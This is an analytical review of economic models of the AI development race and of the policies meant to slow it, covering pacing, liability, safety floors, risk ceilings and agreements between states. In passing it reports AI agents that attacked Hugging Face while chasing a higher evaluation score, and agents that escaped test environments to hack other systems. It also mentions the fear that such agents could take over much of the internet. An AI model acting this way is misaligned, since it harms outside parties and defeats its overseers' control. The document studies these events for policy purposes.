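Companies usually use systems internally before releasing them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a system becomes public, earns money and creates danger only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly returns to full speed can build a lead before its rival notices, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

The next table applies their formulas to the example above with a constant hazard:

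| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

At a hazard of 0.9, a firm that cheats for the full 0.61 units of time gains a lead that raises its profits by 84 percent before its rival can react. If the rival took longer to react, cheating would be too profitable for pacing to survive. At a hazard of 0.6, pacing survives only if cheating is detected almost immediately.

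Firms that want to pace can therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as METR staff, inside the company. That would help only if the rival learns what the evaluators find, so an evaluator who reports privately to the company's board does not shorten the lag.

The model's assumption that unreleased systems are harmless is doubtful. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. If systems can do this kind of damage before release, secret progress endangers everyone, and the case for revealing it is stronger than in the model.

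### Publishing every finding

Gan goes further and asks what would happen if every laboratory immediately published all its capability findings. The laboratories would then share one frontier, and because none could get ahead, they would no longer compete for the prize.

A shared frontier also makes each laboratory take the whole hazard into account. If one of three laboratories does slightly less research, it delays everyone's arrival, including its own, and reduces the shared hazard, each by a third as much as if all three did so. The trade-off between danger and delay is therefore the same for one laboratory as for the industry. In Gan's main scenario, the speed share falls from 50 to 0.06 percent, as it would under a common rule. Ending the contest but keeping separate frontiers would leave the share at 0.33 percent.

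Real releases fall short of this in three ways:

- A release that comes late gives the publisher a head start, so part of the contest returns.
- Laboratories keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up that research.
- Foreign rivals can read what the laboratories publish. Gan's model leaves this out, and notes that publication limited to domestic laboratories would need controls on foreign access.

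Open publication, like a pause, requires an agreement, because a laboratory that publishes everything while its rivals publish nothing gives away its lead. Gan assumes that the prize stays as large as before, although competition between companies with identical technology would probably eliminate much of it. Published findings could also help people who want to misuse them.

Openly publishing research findings removes the advantage that rivals would be racing for. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that evenly matched rivals may cut precautions when they learn how close they are, so disclosing only how well a model performs could increase the risk. Publishing safety research can lower the risk without removing anyone's lead.

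### The pacing debate of 2026

At Davos in January, Hassabis and Amodei favoured a pause if everyone joined it. Their remarks fit the middle range described in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where developers prefer mutual restraint but will not slow down if a rival keeps racing. The remarks do not prove that the industry is in that range, since an executive could say the same thing to sound responsible.

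In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and in November the organizers of a critical statement from the Center for AI Safety faulted it for doing so. In the models, a developer would pause without promising to if the danger were great enough. When the danger is smaller, a promise is useful only if rivals believe it and respond, and the developer will be tempted to break it. Anthropic may have withdrawn a promise it no longer expected to keep. But if rivals had believed the promise, withdrawing it took away one of their reasons to be careful.

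Anthropic continued to support a pause that others would join. In June, it said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

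Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who thought that Anthropic's call was not genuine and that a slowdown was impossible, partly because Elon Musk would never slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, Giansiracusa took Musk to be the type that never stops. If other developers believe this about even one rival, their own willingness to stop matters much less.

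Developers' attitudes had changed by late July. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training and that the industry might have to pace development, Axios reported. The open letter asking the US government to back tools for pacing development also appeared in late July, and its signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's pause shows that a developer will stop temporarily after an obvious failure of its own, but it is not evidence that a developer will stop because of a risk that falls mostly on others.

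In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for September's call to slow the industry: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident could have caused catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. Amodei feared that such a group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

The essay proposes three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Amodei thinks that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models available then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them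 about the dangers of later ones. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, safety advances at the same rate whatever developers have built. If Amodei is right, slowing down has become more productive as models have improved, but a leader that delays it too long may move too far ahead of safety.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman also agreed to admit evaluators. Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Doing so would protect the public from some misuse, but it would also widen the gap between what developers have and what their rivals can see, which would make pacing harder to sustain.

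OpenAI's response is some evidence that rivals will match a voluntary commitment. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, attributes this partly to recruitment: Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and other companies then take more interest in that practice. The race models leave out such effects on staff and customers, so they may underestimate what one developer can achieve. However, the evidence for the recruitment effect is Anthropic's own account. Admitting evaluators also delays a company far less than slowing its research would, so companies may agree to admit evaluators but still refuse to slow down.

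In the newsletter post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto reports that some people called the essay marketing before Anthropic's share sale, while others called it far too weak. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that whoever wins AI wins, and China's response was hostile. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are far enough ahead to slow down without giving up the Western lead. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. Neither argument removes the competitive pressure on a company that believes its foreign rivals will carry on regardless.

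In November, Amodei held that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, although Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Amodei now wants legislation that includes speed limits. These limits would also bind Anthropic's rivals, which fits Bueno de Mesquita's explanation of why companies ask for common rules.

### What the White House accord changes

Because the White House accord sets no limit on speed, each company in Gan's model still has as much to gain from going faster.

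The audits that the accord calls for could still lead companies to do more safety research. Gan tests the effect of this by raising each laboratory's safety share of compute from 5 to 25 percent. The model's formulas imply that the risk would fall from 75 to 46 percent if the laboratories kept their speed share at 50 percent. But the lower risk gives them less reason to hold back, so they raise their speed share to 75 percent, and the risk ends up at 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

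The actual offset would probably be smaller, because these laboratories have no compute left for customers. The accord also does not require a 25 percent safety share, so the fall of about 21 percentage points shows what a very large increase in safety effort might achieve rather than the accord's expected effect.

Better audits might also make each unit of safety research more productive. In Gan's model, when that productivity rises by 25 to 100 percent, the laboratories race faster, which offsets 26 to 34 percent of the benefit but still leaves them safer than before.

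The accord could do more if it helped the companies trust each other, but it does not require them to publish their outside auditors' findings. If the findings stay private, a company cannot learn from them whether a rival is quietly moving ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, publishing each developer's internal capability level would help pacing more than another private audit would, but the accord's signatories might also use that information to judge how hard they need to race.

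### Antitrust limits on cooperation

An agreement among companies to slow down is an agreement among competitors to limit what they develop. *We Must Pace the Frontier* acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants companies to work together voluntarily on standards while legislation is under way.

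*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* discusses forms of cooperation including joint safety tests, reports of incidents and near-misses, shared compute for safety work, and an agreement to pause if a model crosses a safety threshold. It identifies four antitrust concerns: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing markets, and exchanging commercially sensitive information.

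A joint safety test raises relatively few antitrust problems, because the companies can still compete on everything else. An agreed pause is much closer to a restriction on output, since it is meant to delay better products and customers bear some of the harm. The companies could argue that the delay prevents a catastrophe, but a court or regulator would then have to weigh a definite loss of competition against a catastrophe whose probability is disputed.

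Even a weak antitrust case can deter companies from cooperating, since they may prefer to avoid an investigation. Until 2024, joint guidelines from the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission recognized that collaboration between competitors could benefit consumers. That year Anthropic asked regulators to clarify which kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

Antitrust law also makes it harder for developers to share the information that restraint depends on. Developers need to know whether their rivals are secretly speeding up, but competitors could use details of unreleased models and training plans to coordinate their business. Independent evaluators could instead inspect each company's systems and tell the others only whether it is keeping to an agreed limit. Rivals could then check compliance without seeing each other's products or prices, though the limit itself could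 still be unlawful.

A developer that slows down on its own faces less antitrust risk because it has made no agreement with competitors. But in Gan's scenario, this kind of restraint achieves only 27 to 30 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule does.

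## Binding rules, liability and public developers

A government can limit the speed of AGI development even where competitors might not lawfully agree to do so among themselves. It can also require a minimum level of safety, make developers pay for harm, cap the danger they create, run its own project or negotiate with other states. Several of these measures can increase the danger if they are too weak or bind the wrong party.

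### Safety floors

A safety floor is a minimum standard that a product must meet. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models both a company that creates a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. In this model, a weak floor on the specialist alone can leave the final product less safe than no regulation would.

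In the simplest version, the creator moves first and raises safety from 0 to some level, at a cost equal to the square of that level. The specialist can then raise it further, at a cost equal to the square of the increase. Revenue equals the final safety level, because customers pay more for a safer product. If the two companies share revenue equally, each adds 0.25 and the final level is 0.5.

Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49. If the creator does nothing, the specialist has to supply all of it. This costs the specialist 0.240, and its share of the revenue is 0.245, so it barely stays in business. The creator also gets 0.245 without doing any work, compared with a profit of 0.188 before the rule. It therefore stops working on safety, and the final level falls to 0.49.

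The model's formulas give these results for an equal split:

| Floor on creator | Floor on specialist | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In this example, any safety floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. A lower floor changes nothing, because the creator would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far. A floor slightly above 0.5 raises safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor just below the unregulated level will backfire however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

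Safety floors on both companies double the safety level and make both richer. Without regulation, each would like the other to invest more in safety, but neither can rely on it, because extra safety costs the company that provides it more than its half of the extra revenue. The floors hold both companies to a bargain they would otherwise break. This is another reason a company might sincerely ask for regulation.

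Tsoy also models a provider and the firms that build on its model, but finds that a floor does not backfire. A floor below the level that firms choose anyway has no effect, and a higher one increases investment. Tsoy says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues assume stylized quadratic costs and do not model competition and bargaining directly.

Without a floor, the specialist in Laufer and colleagues' model adds 0.25 to safety whatever it receives, so any safety work that the creator skips is missing from the final product. A floor forces the specialist to fill the gap, which lets the creator skip the work without losing much revenue. In Tsoy's model, firms fill the gap even without a floor. Each firm buys safety data until more data would cost more than the accidents it prevents, and it reaches the same total however little the provider has done, so a weak floor gives the provider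 no new opportunity to skimp. Tsoy's provider also negotiates its fee after doing its safety work, so it recovers part of the value of that work. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on the revenue split beforehand.

Which of the two models fits better depends on whether the companies that adapt an AI system already make up for its faults. Both models assume that these companies can. A travel agency can train a chatbot to stop giving bad legal advice, but it probably can't repair one that has learned to deceive its users. A safety floor has to bind the original developer to protect against dangers of that kind. It would also work better with a limit on speed, because the laboratories in Gan's race model respond to a higher safety requirement by racing faster.

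### Liability that exceeds what anyone can pay

In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the loss *D* that each player suffers in a catastrophe does not deter either of them from deploying first. Tan shows that a private liability can break this symmetry, because only the player that deploys has to pay it. If the winner takes everything, the AGI is safe with probability *π*, deploying costs *I* and the liability is *X*, a player deploys once the prize is worth

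*[I + (1 − π)X] / π*.

In the earlier example, *π* was 0.8, *I* was 1 and *D* was 20. Without liability, players deploy once the prize reaches 1.25, but deployment benefits the two players jointly only when the prize exceeds 11.25. A liability of 40 raises the deployment threshold to 11.25. Tan proves that the liability needed to make these thresholds match is always 2*D* in a winner-takes-all race.

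A polluter normally has to pay only for the harm it does to others, because its own losses already discourage it from polluting. Here, a developer's own loss does not discourage it from deploying, since it expects the same loss if its rival deploys. Liability therefore has to cover both developers' losses. With more developers, it would have to cover all of their losses, and a rule meant to protect the public would also have to cover the losses of everyone else.

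Tan considers the suicide region closed at this point, but a player may still race at a loss. When the prize is worth 11.25, the first mover expects to lose 4 after counting the liability. It deploys anyway, because it would also lose 4 by coming second. The rule ensures that deployment is no longer bad for the two players combined, excluding the liability payment.

No firm could pay full liability for an AGI catastrophe, and after an extinction nobody would be left to collect it. If a survivable accident cost each of two developers $1 trillion, full liability would be $2 trillion, more than the $1.5 trillion at which investors valued Anthropic in its share sale. A company that already faces a claim larger than its assets has little reason to care how much larger the claim is.

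Tan's answer is for a developer to put capital into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before deploying. The developer would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. The deposit can be smaller than the liability in the formula, which is charged only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. In the example, the probability of that is 0.2, so the certain loss of a deposit of 8 would deter a developer as much as a liability of 40. But a developer with a certificate forfeits nothing, so the scheme depends on how well the certifiers can recognize a dangerous system.

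Tan accepts that even the collateral would be too large for the worst disasters but argues that partial liability still helps. In the example, a liability of 4 raises the deployment threshold from 1.25 to 2.25. Liability can also be combined with sharing the prize. Without liability, the second mover needs 44 percent of the prize to raise the threshold to 11.25. A liability of 4 lowers that share only to 40 percent, but a liability of 20 halves it to 22 percent.

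Tan also argues that the threat of forfeiture deters existential disasters as well as smaller ones, because a developer cannot tell beforehand which kind a flaw would cause. This seems reasonable where the same tests would catch both kinds of flaw. It is less convincing for a developer that thinks AGI would bring it lasting dominance, since it may be willing to lose the deposit. Tan's players are also states, and no obvious authority could make a state post collateral.

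### Promising both a risk ceiling and a deadline

A risk ceiling limits the danger directly. The AI Futures Project has suggested that outside assessors cap the existential risk each company creates at, for example, 1 percent a month. A government that worries about foreign rivals may also want a deadline, so that no milestone arrives more than a year late. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks under what conditions a government can guarantee both.

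Whether a rule can meet both the hazard ceiling and the deadline depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, so allowing 12 months of delay sets the deadline at 30 months. The ceiling is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. With all compute devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take more than 30 months, and no rule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

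That calculation leaves no compute for building the system. Gan therefore tests a rule called *learn-then-replay*. For 12 months, the laboratory puts all of its compute into safety research. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the full-speed development path a year late, using 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent and putting the rest into safety. Under this rule, the laboratory keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. It remains an open question whether another rule could work between 57 and 69 percent.

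At 69 percent, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in Gan's full-speed scenario. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, the laboratory can learn for only seven and a half months, and customers lose about 4 percent. Better evidence on research productivity would therefore be worth a lot to customers.

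The rule also needs early safety knowledge to remain useful for later systems. If half of it became obsolete over the takeoff period, research would have to be more productive than Gan assumes. Stronger models might also make better research assistants, which is one of the arguments for slowing down late. Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which research compute moves to safety:

| Safety research by the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that lasts | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best start |
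|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| As productive as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Even in the last row, starting too early adds only 3 percentage points to the risk, but starting too late can be much worse. In the basic scenario, a pause of this kind does more harm than good if it starts after about month 17, because the existing system is already dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. Gan's comparison covers only pauses of a fixed length, and the monthly hazard could still exceed the ceiling at any of these risk levels.

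A ceiling on the hazard, the monthly probability of losing control of AI, fixes the risk but lets the arrival date vary. Rules that fix how much compute goes to research and safety make the date predictable, but the risk then depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. Inspectors can check compute more easily than they can estimate the hazard. Gan assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule and that assessors know the hazard, both of which would be hard to ensure.

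A ceiling on one country's developers can also backfire if a foreign rival keeps racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. A ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's own systems, considered alone, from 75 to 65 percent, but with the follower racing it raises the worldwide risk from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when the systems are most dangerous, and this gives the follower time to catch up by building systems that are equally capable but less safe. Limiting capability research to 5 percent of compute throughout and giving safety 25 percent spreads the delay more evenly, and the worldwide risk falls to 41 percent.

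### When sanctions help and when they get in the way

Sanctions punish developers for unsafe conduct without specifying how fast they may go. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies when sanctions would be useful, using *evolutionary game theory*, in which players copy strategies that have done well instead of working out the best one in advance.

In the simulations, 100 developers race in pairs. Some always take precautions, some never do, and some take precautions at first and then copy their opponent's last move. Skipping precautions makes a developer faster by a factor *s*, but carries a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than what developers earn along the way.

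Two thresholds determine the outcome. If everyone is unsafe, the race ends *s* times sooner but each developer keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. Everyone being safe is therefore better for the group when *s*(1 − *p*) is below 1, or

*p > 1 − 1/s*.

But an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Developers who copy success become safe only when the risk is considerably higher, at

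*p > 1 − 1/(3s)*.

For developers that gain 50 percent in speed by skipping precautions, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent:

| Risk of disaster for an unsafe developer | What developers do | What is best for them as a group | Effect of sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skip precautions | Skip precautions | Slow useful progress |
| 33% to 78% | Skip precautions | Take precautions | Can help |
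| Above 78% | Take precautions | Take precautions | None needed |

To be effective, a sanction has to threaten the prize. In the model, a developer that inspectors catch loses its earnings for that round, which are at most 4, while the prize is 10,000 in a race of about 100 rounds. Neither threshold therefore depends on the chance of being caught. If a regulator could instead take the prize from an unsafe winner, by the same formula it would have to do so at least 44 percent of the time to make safe conduct spread when the risk is 60 percent. If the risk were 20 percent, taking the prize more than 72 percent of the time would still make every developer act safely, but the developers' average payoff would fall by a sixth.

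In long races, income earned along the way matters more than the prize, and safe developers usually do better if the risk or the chance of detection is high enough. Han and colleagues find that developers may then be so cautious that encouraging them to take more risk would raise their average payoff.

The warning against regulating low-risk races applies to this group of developers, not to society. In the main version of the model, only the unsafe developer suffers the disaster. Han and colleagues get similar results when the racers share it, but they still leave out harm to the public. If a disaster harms many people outside the race, precautions are worthwhile at a much lower risk than 33 percent. The model is therefore more useful for ordinary product failures, and for its point that small fines do little in a race for a very large prize.

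### A cautious public developer

A government could build AGI more carefully than private developers do, instead of restraining them. According to UChicago News, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project which puts safety before speed could improve outcomes by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private competitors to be more cautious.

The article adds that Switzerland is advancing a similar model, without naming a project. The best-known Swiss candidate is Apertus, a language model that the federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in 2025, along with its training data and methods. Apertus shows that public institutions can build a large language model in the open, but its largest version had 70 billion parameters and it was never a contender in the race to AGI. It therefore provides little evidence of how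 private developers would respond to a public rival that might win.

There is an obvious objection, because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more competitors make the race riskier. The worked example from earlier sections can show which effect is stronger. It starts with two private firms, each with 0.5 units of resources. In the last three rows, a public developer joins them and spends only 10 percent of its resources on speed:

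| Developers | Private firms' speed share | Conditional risk | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two private firms | 25.0% | 62.5% | 4.0 |
| Three private firms with 0.5 each | 30.8% | 65.4% | 2.2 |
| Public developer brings 0.5 of its own | 27.2% | 62.2% | 3.1 |
| Public developer brings 1.0 of its own | 23.0% | 45.9% | 3.0 |
| Public developer takes a third of each firm's resources | 27.2% | 74.8% | 4.7 |

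A public developer with the same budget as each private firm hardly changes the risk. It is safer than its rivals, but they respond to the extra competition by going faster, and AGI arrives sooner. With twice the budget, the public developer lowers the risk considerably and the private firms slow down. If it takes its researchers and chips from private firms, the risk rises because every developer's safety budget shrinks.

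Private firms slow down only if they would rather lose to the public developer than keep racing each other. Each firm's payoff from the two-firm race is −0.125. Its payoff from losing to the public developer is minus half the probability that the public AGI is catastrophic, so it prefers to lose only if that probability is below 25 percent. In this example, the public developer needs about two-thirds more resources than each private firm to bring the probability below that level.

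A public project therefore has to be well funded and much safer than its rivals, and it has to stay cautious even though a government that fears losing to another country may tell its own developer to hurry. A public AGI would also give great power to whoever controls the state. Taking over an existing developer would avoid adding a competitor. If one of three equal private firms became public and cut its speed share to 10 percent, the conditional risk in the example would fall slightly, from 76.9 to 74.8 percent, and the expected wait would rise from 3.3 to 4.7.

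### Agreements between states

Domestic rules don't bind foreign developers, so a government may want other states to slow down too. The AI Futures Project's Plan A has the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres. *Agreements Have a Clock*, another of Gan's papers, examines how long two rivals could sustain such a pause.

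The danger in any such pause is that one country secretly carries on. The other then has to find out and restart its own programme before it loses its lead. In the scenario, the follower would need 12 months, twice its current lag, to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from what the leader has already discovered.

Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up faster, leaving less time to respond, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed. Catching up takes 12 months if the follower cheats at the start, 8.6 months if it cheats after one year and 5.7 months if it cheats after two.

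Gan combines this with a game in which both countries pay for monitoring. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it advances secretly without being caught in time. If the other side catches it in time and restarts, it falls back to 1.0. Cheating does not pay if the chance of being caught is at least

*(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0)*,

or about 32 percent. As the time to respond shrinks, monitors have to find violations faster to keep up that chance, which costs more. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. With Gan's assumed monitoring costs, the agreement stops being worthwhile once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

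| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | Never |

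These dates depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration. The direction of the effect is more reliable. If computing capacity did not grow during the pause, the follower would need the same time to catch up whenever it started cheating, so a limit on new chips would address the cause of the problem. Without such a limit, Plan A's five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring or a rival that is further behind.

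The threat to restart development if someone cheats must also be believable. In Gan's takeoff scenario, where the risks are much higher, a race that begins at the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader would rather fall behind than join that race, so the threat does not deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, the risk falls enough to make the threat believable. At the baseline monitoring cost, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

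Even where the agreement holds, a country that cheated would have a 32 percent chance of being caught, so it would succeed about two times in three. Racing also remains an equilibrium, so monitoring makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. However, the game may exaggerate how tempting cheating is. In the game, being overtaken is decisive, but in Gan's simulation a leader that waits out a 36-month pause still finishes first.

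If both countries keep a 24-month pause and do safety research, the worldwide risk falls from 80 to 7 percent, provided that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's systems. If it can't, and the follower completes its own takeoff, the risk is still 79 percent. An agreement that doesn't cover what the follower does after the pause may therefore achieve much less than it seems to.

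### What current laws act on

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers with annual revenue above $500 million 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The Paypers describes both laws in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), Illinois's SB 315 adds the first requirement in any US state for annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

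The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

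| Law | Speed | Safety effort | Information | Liability for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Indirectly, through published frameworks | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Indirectly, through published frameworks | Yes | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Indirectly, through audits | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | Only by delaying or blocking release | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these laws limits how fast a developer may improve its models internally, and neither does the White House accord. The three state laws mainly require disclosure. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published framework, and an incident report may warn officials about a fault that other developers share. But rivals can't learn from either whether the company is secretly speeding up, and in Fudenberg and Koh's models restraint depends on that information.

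The fines punish companies for breaking the rules and do not increase with the harm the companies cause. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company above the law's threshold. The EU's maximum is much larger, but still small compared with the forfeits in Tan's example, where a deposit large enough to deter an uncertified deployment was worth about 70 percent of the prize. Illinois's audits could eventually provide the kind of independent check that such a deposit requires.

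The EU's law comes closest to placing safety floors on both the creator of a model and the companies that adapt it. At present its duties fall mainly on the creator, because a July 2026 amendment postponed those for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). In Laufer and colleagues' model, starting with the creator is the better option, since a floor on the creator alone raised safety from 0.5 to 0.75, while a weak floor on the adapting company alone lowered it.

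The Act's reach into development is still unsettled. Reuters reported on December 4, 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the EU can keep a dangerous model off the market but has much less power over what a developer does with it before release.

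## Testing the models against experiments and company behaviour

Gan calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism, but it is familiar mainly from theory. The race models do make predictions that researchers could check against what people and companies do:

- Developers give safety a smaller share of their resources when rivals enter or catch up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict this for an industry that splits a fixed pool among more firms, and Armstrong and colleagues predict it for a leader whose visible lead shrinks.
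- A developer that is behind takes more risk than one that is ahead. This happens in Armstrong and colleagues' model when each developer knows only its own capability, and in Stafford and colleagues' model when a laggard expects to lose by waiting.
- When one developer visibly slows down, its rivals slow down too, but by less. In Gan's main scenario, they ignore a small slowdown altogether.

Evidence on close races would be especially useful, because Emery-Xu and colleagues' model and Stafford and colleagues' model disagree about how dangerous they are.

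### An experiment with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, put people into a race of this kind. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points that round. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100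 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only the winner, or both players if they tied, risked a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The loser kept its small earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a 60 percent maximum, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

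If each player picks one option and keeps to it for the whole race, the expected earnings in points are:

| Risk cap | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | Both unsafe |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | Both safe, or both unsafe |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | Both safe, or both unsafe |

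Against a safe rival, safe play earns 59 and unsafe play earns 121.6 × (1 − cap), so unsafe play earns more while the cap is below about 0.515. Against an unsafe rival, safe play earns 5.4 and unsafe play earns 68 × (1 − cap), so unsafe play earns more while the cap is below about 0.921. Mutual unsafe play is therefore the only equilibrium below the first threshold, and mutual safety is the only one above the second. Between the two thresholds the game is a stag hunt, in which both are equilibria.

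Real players can also react to each other, so always playing safe is a poor strategy. A player who is unsafe once and then copies a safe rival stays half a step ahead and wins with almost no risk. Domingos and Han therefore added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. With these strategies included, the only equilibrium at a 90 percent cap is to start safe and then copy. At caps of 10 and 60 percent, players in equilibrium are unsafe from the start.

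*Humans Are More Diverse*, a later study by Domingos, Han and others, reconstructed the evolutionary version of this model, in which players copy successful strategies. That version predicts that players make unsafe choices 99 percent of the time when the cap is 10 percent, 98 percent when it is 60 percent, and 2 percent when it is 90 percent.

After the first round, however, people chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time at the 10 percent cap and 56 percent at both higher caps. The evolutionary model came close to these numbers only when Domingos and Han assumed that players often changed strategy at random and had only a weak tendency to copy more successful players.

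Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered the hypothesis that people would choose more safely at 90 percent than at 60. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations in the opposite direction. A test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices either.

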